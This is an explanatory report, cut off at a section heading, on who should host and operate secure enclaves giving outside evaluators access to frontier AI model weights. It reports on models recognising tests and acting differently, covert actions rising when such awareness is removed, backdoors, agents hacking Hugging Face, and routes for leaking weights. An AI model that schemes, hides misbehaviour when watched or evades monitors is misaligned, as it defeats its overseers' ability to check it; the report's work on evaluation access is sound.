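# Who should host and operate secure enclaves for outside access to AI model weights

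## What does the custodian of an enclave for model weights control?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights through dozens of layers, and produces a score for every word fragment that might come next. The program that does the multiplying is comparatively short. Most of the expense of making the model goes into its weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model on other machines and retrain it to remove the developer's safeguards.

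Some developers publish their weights, but the companies with the strongest models do not, so outsiders can study those models only through the access each company provides. One form of access is a secure enclave, a controlled environment where outsiders can use the weights but cannot take them away. The custodian is the body accountable for the site and machines that hold the weights. The operator runs the enclave from day to day, admitting users, approving their code and releasing their results. One body can fill both roles, and much of the disagreement about hosting is about whether it should do so.

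### Why outsiders want to see inside

An evaluator, meaning any outside person or body that tests or studies a model, can have one of three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads replies. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word it might have chosen. White-box access means using the weights themselves and seeing every internal state. Most evaluators get only black-box access, according to OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme of a Brussels meeting that this nonprofit software group helped to organise.

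The main criticism of black-box testing is that evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that the results vary with the evaluator's skill at eliciting a capability, and that such tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. Deeper access makes other methods possible.

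An evaluator who can record a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as text passes through its layers, can use them to train a probe. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern. The evaluator can use it to check whether the pattern associated with lying appears while the model is giving an innocent-looking answer.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, so an evaluator can try to weaken the internal signal for "this is a test" and see whether the model still behaves well. The safety lab Apollo Research (2026) wants evaluations that are hard to game, especially for loss-of-control risks. It had earlier raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored low on deception partly because the model recognised that it was being tested.

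Fine-tuning is a short round of further training on new examples. A model that will not explain how to grow a pathogen may lack the information, or it may have it and refuse. Training it briefly on compliant answers helps show which is true, and so gives a more reliable upper bound on what a thief or a determined customer could get out of it. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, and reserve the white-box label for evaluators who can also write the loss function, the formula used to measure the model's error during training.

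Someone has to run each of these operations on the weights, but the evaluator does not need to possess the weights for any of them. The case for enclaves depends on this difference.

How much of this a developer ought to allow is unsettled. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access and leaves the word open. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to fill it in:

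- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, such as the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, including how the developer ran its own tests and on how large a sample. It might suit a release with a significant jump in capability.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, up to full internal evaluation reports. It might suit a step change in capability, or a case where the decision to release depends on the outcome.

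They match AL1 to the Code's phrase "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. If this matching is right, a developer who offers only black-box access already meets one of the Code's standards, and the Code gives little leverage to anyone who wants AL3.

### Why developers will not send a copy

Nobody can recall a leaked copy of the weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, give leakage of the weights or the architecture as the biggest reason for refusing outside access, and say that even the size of the weights file can be sensitive. (They write for Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting, so they have an interest in the problem having a solution.) Smaller disclosures also add up. An evaluator may be able to work out the width of a model's layers from the probabilities it returns. Activations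 and gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights) make it easier to reconstruct some of the weights. Charnock and colleagues think a leak by evaluators is unlikely and manageable, but note that people who review several companies' models can carry know-how from one company to the next without noticing. The defence think tank RUSI (2026) maps kinds of access against kinds of risk in a matrix.

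Evaluators also have secrets to protect. If test questions reach the developer, they can end up in training data, and the next model then scores well because it has already seen them. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which found that researchers had exposed 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by running their tests through the usual interfaces. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods of outside testing protect the evaluator's secrets especially poorly. A host therefore has to keep secrets for both the evaluator and the developer, who do not trust each other.

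### A guarded room, or a chip that locks out its owner

The older kind of enclave is a room. Visitors can reach the servers holding the weights only from terminals inside it. Staff check identities, escort people in and out, ban wireless devices and inspect whatever leaves. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use such rooms, escorts and personnel checks. These measures protect the weights from visitors, but they don't protect against the host, since whoever administers the servers can read both the unencrypted weights and the evaluator's questions.

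A hardware enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment, aims to take that privilege away by having the processor encrypt the memory with keys that never leave it. Computers have long encrypted data on disks and networks, but Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that while a program runs, its data is readable in memory to anyone with privileged access to the machine. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI blames this gap for some customers' reluctance to put sensitive work in the cloud. Large models run on graphics processors, or GPUs, and NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to offer a hardware enclave. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that the ordinary processor beside the GPU also handles the weights and the text, so both processors have to be enclaves.

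NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* sets out how the parts fit together. Applied to a developer and an evaluator, the sequence runs as follows.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and supplies them with a software image, a complete package of the programs that will run the model. The encrypted file can now sit on somebody else's disk.
2. The host starts the image on an approved machine. As the software loads, the hardware takes a measurement of it, a fingerprint that comes out differently if anyone has altered the code.
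3. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement. This is attestation.
4. The report goes to a key-release service, which controls the decryption key and has a list of approved fingerprints. The service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the list.
5. If they match, the service sends the key into the enclave. If they do not, the key stays where it is and the host has a file that it cannot read.
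6. The software inside decrypts the weights, runs the evaluator's test and sends the results out by the agreed route.

Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe, so somebody has to have read the code. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats the scheme does not cover: a malicious image, a flaw in the code inside the enclave, an application that logs what it should not, a corrupted administrator of the key-release service, side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces) and physical attack. Chipmakers have given up some resistance to tampering in exchange for speed, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), so customers must still trust the cloud company to guard the building.

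Someone also has to supply the list of approved fingerprints. Google publishes reference values and source code for the operating system of Confidential Space, its enclave service. But *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot rebuild a given version and get the same fingerprint, because each build takes private signing keys as an input. Outsiders therefore still have to trust Google that the reference values match the published code.

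### The powers that come with hosting

Hosting an enclave brings together at least ten powers, and hardware enclaves weaken only some of them.

The owner of the machines holds three of the custodian's powers. It decides whether suitable machines are available, controls physical entry to the building, and can shut the enclave down. Encryption does not limit these powers. In NVIDIA's own description, the platform operator can still cut the power, block the network or refuse to start the enclave. NVIDIA treats the operator as trusted for availability, which means the other parties have no technical remedy if the operator does any of these things.

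Holding the decryption keys and choosing the software are formally separate powers, but each depends heavily on the other. A key-holder who approves a doctored image has in effect given the weights away, and attestation will correctly confirm that the doctored image is running. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* lists the environment where engineers develop and build enclave software as a component of the system, alongside the service that runs the model and the procedure for loading it. That seems right, since an attacker who controls the build doesn't need to break the chip's security.

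An enclave log that records prompts contains the test questions, so anyone who reads it can pass them to the developer.

The host may also decide whom to admit and how long their access lasts. The EU Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that this is enough time to find obvious vulnerabilities but usually too short to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

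Finally, the custodian controls which results leave the enclave. A reviewer who approves exports can undermine a study by releasing too little, or let the weights leak gradually by releasing too much. Someone also decides whether the findings can be published. An evaluator who needs the developer's consent to publish is closer to a consultant than to an auditor, no matter how good their access is.

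There is no technical reason for one body to hold all ten. NVIDIA's scheme for companies that rent out models on other people's hardware deliberately splits the ten among different parties. The model's owner writes the conditions for releasing the key. A key-release authority applies those conditions and by default has no administrative control of the machines. The platform operator runs the machines and never gets the key. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). The trial also divided the approvals, so that each side could approve or deny every computation. The stakes were low, since the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the biology questions were public. Google DeepMind (2026) has since applied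 the approach to a proprietary Gemini model.

In the GPT-2 trial, the evaluation ran in under two hours once everything was in place. *Double Blind Evals* finds that the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review, not computing. If that holds, the operator's legal and review processes affect how much research gets done at least as much as the custodian's hardware does.

### Whom each arrangement asks the parties to trust

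Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research India built TRUCE, a platform for running secret tests on models. It supports five arrangements. In each, a model answers t questions, each answer scores z = 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the parties learn the accuracy, (z₁ + … + zₜ)/t. The arrangements differ in who sees the weights and the questions during the test.

When the developer hosts the model and answers queries through its interface, it keeps the weights private but sees every question. If the owner of the questions hosts instead, the questions stay private but that owner needs the weights, so Rajore and colleagues reserve this arrangement for models that anyone can download. A trusted third party can receive both the weights and the questions and run the test on them unencrypted, but it then sees everything, and each side depends on its honesty and security. A hardware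 enclave on a shared platform receives both in encrypted form and decrypts them only inside the enclave. Secure multi-party computation needs no host. The developer's and evaluator's machines exchange scrambled messages until they compute the score, and neither party learns anything else. However, both must know the model's architecture, which is one of the things frontier developers want to hide.

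Attention has settled on hardware because it is much faster than multi-party computation and moves far less data. In the measurements on Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, a test item took 0.0530 seconds with a trusted third party, 0.0535 seconds in a hardware enclave and 12.3 seconds with multi-party computation. The full test of 5,153 items moved about 199,000 gigabytes between the machines with multi-party computation, compared with 26 gigabytes for the other two methods. Enclaves without GPU support perform worse. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system in which an auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions, and the developer supplies the model. It used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and cost 21.7 times as much as ordinary GPU inference.

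With a hardware enclave, people no longer have to trust the host's whole staff, but they do have to trust the chip, the build process and whoever controls physical access to the hardware. Rajore and colleagues say that no entity, including the host, can get into an enclave, which is too strong a claim given NVIDIA's list of exclusions.

TRUCE also releases very little, only a score per test, and research on a model's internals needs much more. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, from the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, proposes a design for such research. It combines a hardware enclave with a standard interface that gives evaluators analytical signals without the raw weights, and with controls on what leaves the enclave, which limit how much anyone could extract. The design has three deployment topologies, which distribute trust among the parties differently so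 that as many developers as possible can accept one. According to the paper, the hardware is ready for production, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

Parts of such an interface do exist. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has run vllm-lens, the UK institute's open-source tool for recording activations, inside enclaves on a model of about 744 billion weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that encryption slowed this work by 33 to 38 per cent, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for ordinary use of a model. Nearly all the difference comes from traffic between the processor and the GPU. Normally the processor sends the GPU one instruction to replay a saved sequence of operations. The recording tool has to interrupt at each layer, so the processor must send hundreds of instructions per word fragment, each over an encrypted link.

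### One request, followed through

Suppose a small evaluation group wants activations from a model that its developer plans to release in six weeks. The group has 2,000 secret questions and a probe for deception. A cloud company provides the machines, a nonprofit operates the enclave, and the developer insists on keeping the keys. The ten powers might then be divided as follows.

| Power | Who holds it | What the holder could do |
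|---|---|---|
| Owning the machines | Cloud company | Decline to provide suitable ones |
| Physical entry | Cloud company | Let someone attack the hardware and extract the weights |
| Decryption keys | Developer | Withhold the key and end the study |
| Choosing the software | Nonprofit, after developer and evaluator have both read the code | Hide a way out for the weights or the questions |
| Admitting people | Nonprofit | Let in a thief or keep out a critic |
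| Reading logs | Nonprofit, with prompts removed | Reveal what the evaluator is looking for |
| Approving exports | Nonprofit, under rules the developer has signed | Release too much or too little |
| Switching off | Cloud company | Stop the work at any point |
| Timetable | Developer and evaluator, by contract | Agree on too few days |
| Publication | Evaluator, after the developer has had two weeks to flag trade secrets | Expose a secret |

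Exports cause the most trouble. In a model with 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, every word fragment produces 655,360 activations, or about 1.3 megabytes at two bytes each. If each of the 2,000 questions, together with its answer, runs to 500 fragments, the full record comes to 1.3 terabytes, which no reviewer can read. The file's shape would also reveal the number of layers and their width. The obvious remedy is to run the probe inside the enclave and export only its 2,000 scores. The developer will like that, but the evaluator can then no longer search the raw record for something the probe was not built to find.

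Ordinary cloud staff could not leak the weights with their usual tools, though someone left alone with the machine for long enough might. The nonprofit could leak them if it got a hidden way to export them past two groups of reviewers. The developer could also leak them from its own copies, because the enclave protects only the copy inside it.

The developer is also best placed to spoil the test, because it could supply a slightly different model from the one it means to sell. Attestation can help establish which file the enclave loaded, but matching that file to the one customers later use requires another check. Models often change in the last weeks before release anyway. The nonprofit could spoil the test more simply by passing on the questions.

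Stopping the work is easiest, because the cloud company, the developer and the nonprofit can each do it alone. Splitting the powers makes it harder for any one body to steal the weights, but it also lets more bodies stop the research. With six weeks until release, a month's delay does about as much damage as a refusal. Giving the keys to a neutral body would remove one of the developer's vetoes, but only if the developer trusted that body to apply the release policy and protect the keys from intruders.

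### The candidates

Five kinds of organization could be the custodian. The developer can keep the weights on its own systems and let evaluators in. Commercial cloud providers such as Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services already rent out hardware enclaves. Nonprofit intermediaries, with OpenMined the one example so far, could operate an enclave on rented machines or conceivably own one. Governments have set up safety institutes whose own staff test models, including Britain's AI Security Institute, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. National laboratories, such as those that maintain the American nuclear arsenal, have classified environments, which are government-approved rooms and networks for secret work, open only to people with a security clearance.

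This report compares possible hosts on five criteria. Developer trust is a company's willingness to put its weights on the host's machines. Evaluator independence is an outsider's freedom to choose the tests, keep them secret and publish the findings. Legal exposure is the liability each party takes on when the weights or people cross a corporate or national boundary. National security covers the risk that a hostile state gets the weights through the host, and the question of which foreign nationals may have access to them. Cost covers the machines, the guards and the time of lawyers and code reviewers, as well as who pays for them.

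## What is gained and lost when outsiders work on the developer's own systems?

Outsiders usually test closed models on the developer's own machines. The developer is then both custodian and operator, and holds nearly all of a host's powers. But the weights don't have to move, and evaluators may get access to staff, records and computing power that no other host could offer.

### Rooms, laptops, accounts and interfaces

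The simplest arrangement is for outsiders to visit the developer's offices. In July and August 2026, two staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were studying an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the visit in enough detail to show how much the developer decides.

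Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish would put visitors under stricter conditions, in guarded rooms that block sound and radio signals, like those used in the nuclear and intelligence industries. They think such rooms could easily be cost-effective in AI hubs and universities, but they leave estimating the cost to later work. They also don't know whether working in one would cut an auditor's productivity by a fifth or by a factor of ten.

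Their softer alternative is a locked-down laptop. It has no USB port, printer or external display, and its operating system does little except identify the user and connect to the developer's research system. The developer can lock it remotely if the user behaves oddly. The laptop protects the weights far better than it protects trade secrets. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, makes a one-terabyte file. If a screen shows 2,500 bytes at a time, someone photographing one screen a second would need nearly 13 years to copy the file, but a description of the model's architecture fits on a single screen.

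A staff-like account lets the evaluator log in to systems that employees use. Charnock and colleagues list limits that other industries place on auditors: accounts that expire automatically, access only to what the role needs, and a separation of duties. Access can still be broad within such limits. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee could read OpenAI's codebase and internal documents and interview about a dozen of its staff.

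Evaluators can also work from their own offices if the developer builds an interface that lets them read or alter some of the model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

### What evaluators gain

When outsiders work on the developer's own systems, nobody makes a second copy of the weights. In January 2024, a model with 70 billion weights leaked after its developer, the French company Mistral, had shared it with a few other companies. Volkov and colleagues cite reports that an employee of one of those companies leaked it. The companies wanted the model for products, not testing, but any outside host also has employees who could leak the weights.

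Outsiders who work on the developer's own systems can use tools and computing power that are already in place. The visitors to OpenAI had about 1,300 agent transcripts to review, and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits in six days. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and gave them a model without the safety filters that had hampered their analysis. They also questioned nine of the company's researchers in some depth, which another host could not have offered even if it had bought the same computing power.

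Help from a developer's staff can change what an outside test finds. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, quote Anthropic staff on an early test of one of the company's models by METR, then called ARC. The staff realised afterwards that they could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its methods.

The developer's systems also hold the model's training history. *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of interviews by TechCrunch, reports that evaluators want to see checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves at intervals during training. Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR.AI, said that comparing checkpoints could show when a worrying behaviour first appeared. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research wants to check whether a model ever tried to undermine its own alignment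 training. The public currently has to rely on what the companies say about this. A developer could send checkpoints to an enclave elsewhere, but the logs and training environments that explain them are part of its own systems, so there is no obvious alternative to working inside the company for this kind of research.

### What evaluators get in practice

Most evaluators have had much less access. Charnock and colleagues surveyed public evaluation reports up to January 2026 and found that black-box access was the norm, sometimes with the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). Companies had occasionally let outsiders fine-tune a model on their own data or see the probabilities of its output words. OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details such as known vulnerabilities.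 But the survey found no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Information was just as scarce, and no company appeared to have given evaluators more than an outline of its training data, such as which topics it had left out. When METR tested one OpenAI model, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. That is useful, but much less so than seeing the results. No company appeared to have given evaluators more time than the EU Code's 20 business days. These shortages make one another worse, since an evaluator with a week cannot read a long internal report or make much use of activations.

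Charnock and colleagues relied on public documents, so private arrangements may have been better. Access has also widened since. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in outside evaluators with employee-level access. A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton soon set conditions for this, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

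On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the promised employee-level access. Stan (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The auditors' independence will depend heavily on what the contracts let the developer decide.

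### What the developer still decides

The developer chooses which version of the model to show, and Bucknall and colleagues describe a commercial motive for switching versions, since the one that does best in a safety test may not be the most useful to customers. They compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars recognised an official test from signs such as speed and the position of the steering wheel, then changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and runs the system itself. The comparison shows that a developer could switch versions, but Bucknall and colleagues give no example of one doing so.

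The visitors to OpenAI could not query the main model involved in the incident. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may well have been prudent, but it meant that the visitors had to study the model's behaviour from records.

OpenAI also had a large say over the investigation's scope and evidence. It set the dates to be covered. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request, and left out whether the company's safeguards had worked and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, then invited the visitors back and gave them a much fuller set after they noted gaps in the record. The visitors fairly praise the company for this, but they got the fuller set because OpenAI was willing to share it. They also did much of their analysis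 with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, because that was the tool OpenAI had provided.

The most open dispute is over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, arguing that findings could reveal trade secrets. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. The outside investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version.

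METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*. None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. Each company could still redact information about itself, and could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its information. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It stands by those conclusions, and there is no sign that a company suppressed an important finding. But an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, and readers cannot tell how much this affected the report.

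### Do evaluators need secrecy too?

When outsiders run tests on the developer's machines, the developer can read the test questions. Some developers promise customers that they will keep no data, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether the promise covers outside evaluations, or how anyone could verify it. Because of this risk, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private set.

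Bucknall and colleagues define a privacy problem as an overlap between the information that the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator (P_M) and the information that the evaluator needs from the owner (R_E), written P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅. The problem is mutual if what the evaluator wants to hide (P_E) also overlaps with what the owner needs from the evaluator (R_M), written P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅.

Activations, architecture and training data are clear examples of the first overlap. The case for the second is weaker, because a developer has no legitimate need for the test questions themselves. It needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and handling secrets safely, and the easiest way to get it is to watch everything the evaluator does. Bucknall and colleagues call this need indirect. If a trusted third party ran the machines and could give the same assurance, the second overlap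 would shrink or vanish, so the conflict over the evaluator's secrets seems to come mostly from who the operator is. Bucknall and colleagues propose a neutral intermediary, but expect developers to resist giving up control.

How much secrecy matters also depends on the study. Benchmarks need to be kept secret, and a probe for deception loses value if the developer trains the model not to trigger it. But the visitors to OpenAI lost little from the company being able to see their work, because they were reading records of past events and had agreed their questions in advance.

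There are two arguments for letting the developer, or even the public, see more of an evaluator's work. The first is that evaluators make mistakes, so others should be able to check what they did. Bucknall and colleagues answer that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators, and that less sensitive tests could be more open. The second is that developers can help only if they know what the evaluator is doing. Bucknall and colleagues would instead give evaluators more access and information, and accept that evaluators will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew. This works less well for the OpenAI visit, where the visitors relied on staff to explain how the company had assembled its data. But evaluators can often ask such questions about the system without revealing the test items.

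### The gap between inside and outside teams

The best evidence that access changes results comes from *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing. The paper discusses models that notice when someone is testing them. An outsider who can read the chain of thought will catch the cases where the model writes down its suspicion. Anthropic used internal probes on its Mythos Preview model and found unverbalised awareness of being tested in 6.5 per cent of cases, while the model put that awareness into words in 0.8 per cent. At those rates, a reader of 1,000 transcripts would find about 8 cases, and the probes would flag about 65 others.

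The probes may make errors, and an outsider without access to activations cannot check them. But a second result suggests that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of the o3 model partway through its tasks. Removing the model's thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Both changes are consistent with such an effect, though their sizes aren't directly comparable because the baselines differ. Ordinary black-box access does not let anyone edit the reasoning, so Apollo Research needed OpenAI's permission to run the experiment.

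Apollo Research and AVERI conclude that outside evaluators should have access parity, meaning access functionally equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used. The developer can refuse if it demonstrates that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative would support equally good tests. For example, Anthropic suppressed the internal signal for "this is a test" in some of its models and saw certain kinds of misbehaviour increase. Under parity, it would have to give outsiders an interface that lets them suppress that signal too. Apollo Research makes its money from evaluations and would benefit from this rule, but Anthropic's results support the claim that an outside team limited to outputs can miss what an inside team sees.

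Developers' first objection is likely to be security. Besides the risk of leaks, an evaluator with an unguarded version of a model could misuse it. Evaluators do take precautions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with the most sensitive work confined to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. The Mistral leak is a weak argument against parity, because parity does not require anyone to hand over a copy. The burden on the developer's staff may be a better objection, since they have to build the interfaces, supervise the evaluators and answer their questions, often in the busy weeks before a release.

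In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, described outside assessors as a complement to internal teams, not a replacement. They can check a developer's tests, apply their own methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. The Forum values their independent judgment, but says that they should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and should first show that they can protect secrets. Parity requires the developer to justify withholding access that its own team had, whereas the Forum's minimum-information principle more or less requires the evaluator to justify asking for it. That is hard to do in advance, because the evaluator may need to examine the model's internals to learn that its outputs were misleading.

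A weakness of parity is that a developer takes on an obligation to outsiders only if it looks inside its own model. Apollo Research and AVERI partly address this by asking for minimum access in every case: raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, intermediate activations, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. They do not say who would judge a developer's claim that some form of access is unnecessary.

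### Which safeguards would restore independence?

Fixed publication rights would help the most for the least effort. A contract signed before the work starts can guarantee publication after a set period, limit redactions to named categories, require each redaction to be marked in the report, and forbid silent withdrawal. These terms are fairly easy to enforce because anyone can see whether the report was published.

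Logging model versions gives limited protection against a developer switching models. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about its design. The developer could also lodge a fingerprint of the weights file with a third party before the test and again at release. A developer that switched models would then have to lie on the record, which is a real deterrent. But the developer's own machines would calculate the fingerprint and load the file, so the log could not prove that the listed version had answered the questions.

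Outside control of the test set is similarly limited, because the developer can still read the questions during the test. An evaluator can write the questions, reveal them only when the test begins and never reuse them. This keeps old questions from inflating the next model's score, but the evaluator has to write new ones each time. Hiding the questions during the test as well would require a double-blind evaluation, in which the developer cannot see the questions and the evaluator cannot see the weights.

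None of these safeguards lets an outsider insist on a test. While access is voluntary, the developer decides whom to invite and can end the arrangement if it dislikes the terms. A legal duty to admit evaluators would change that, though Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted one could make the models less secure. Even under a well-drafted duty, the developer would still control the machines that produce the evidence. The highest of the proposed AI Assurance Levels, a scale for audits, requires verification that holds up against deception, which an evaluator working only on the developer's systems will struggle to provide.

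## Can a commercial cloud host the weights without being trusted with them?

An evaluator who works on the developer's systems has to accept the developer's account of what ran on them. Renting a hardware enclave from a cloud company can avoid this problem. In principle, the cloud company's staff cannot read what is inside the enclave, and neither the developer nor the evaluator has to show its secrets to the other.

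This protection works fairly well against curious employees and other customers of the same cloud. It is much weaker against a cloud company that decides to attack its own customer, because the company has physical access to the machine. How much that matters depends on who owns the cloud. In the first test of a proprietary model, Google owned both the cloud and the model.

### Two customers in one machine

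A dishonest host could read the data passing through its computers, or it could run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* calls protection against the first privacy and against the second veracity. A hardware enclave provides privacy through encrypted memory and veracity through attestation, but a cloud company could defeat both with the manufacturer's help, because the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and vouches for the keys derived from them. Customers have to believe that the two companies have too little to gain from colluding.

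A double-blind evaluation has to protect two customers from each other as well as from the host. The classic example is the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can start an enclave containing a short public program that takes two numbers, outputs which person has more and deletes everything. Both people read the program, check its fingerprint and then send their numbers.

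Testing a model is harder because the programs are partly secret too. The developer's inference code, which runs the model, reveals the architecture, and the evaluator's code may reveal what the evaluator is looking for. OpenMined proposes letting each side hide parts of its code if the enclave certifies that the hidden parts call only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. This is possible because even secret code is made up of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that are not secret. The restriction blocks the obvious ways to send data out, but it gives less protection against leaks through the results, since an evaluator's hidden code might encode information about the weights in an innocent-looking output. The developer therefore still needs to limit how much output leaves the enclave.

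### The double-blind pilot of 2026

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outsiders had tested one of its models without seeing the weights or showing Google the questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, present this as ending an old trade-off in which either the evaluator risked exposing its prompts or the developer risked exposing its weights. The technical paper, *Double Blind Evals*, describes the method.

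Two outside groups took part. AVERI used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the replies and had its own staff grade them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used a private set of prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

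The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the smaller Gemini versions. It ran on a single machine in Google Cloud, with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100, both working as enclaves. PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software, handled the submissions and approvals. The procedure has seven steps.

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs them, the evaluator gathers its prompts and testing code, and the two confirm that they want to work together.
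2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock model or mock benchmark for the other to practise on. For plain questions and answers, naming a standard interface is enough.
5. Each side uploads its real code, with any redactions, and its private model or prompts.
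6. Each side reads the other's code, along with the enclave's certificate about the hidden parts, and approves or refuses it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the results to whichever party, or parties, they chose beforehand.

Whoever launches the enclave can switch it off, but the two sides are otherwise equal. This made little difference in the pilot, because Google owned the machine and could have stopped the test no matter who launched the enclave.

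Google DeepMind and its partners have published no scores in the technical paper or the announcement, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* gives none either. The pilot is therefore evidence that organizations can complete the procedure, but the public can't learn from it how safe Gemini is. Readers also can't tell whether the model behaved normally inside the enclave. The partners could have checked this with little effort by running some public prompts twice, once in the enclave and once through Google's ordinary interface.

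The enclave returned text, and nobody recorded activations, steered the model or fine-tuned it. This was therefore black-box testing with much better secrecy, and it does not show whether Google would accept white-box research under the same arrangement.

Model size is another gap. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 H100s before counting working memory. *Double Blind Evals* names clusters of many confidential machines as the next milestone. Pour Demain's work with a model of 744 billion weights suggests that this is within reach, although that model was open, so theft was not a concern.

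### How blind was Google?

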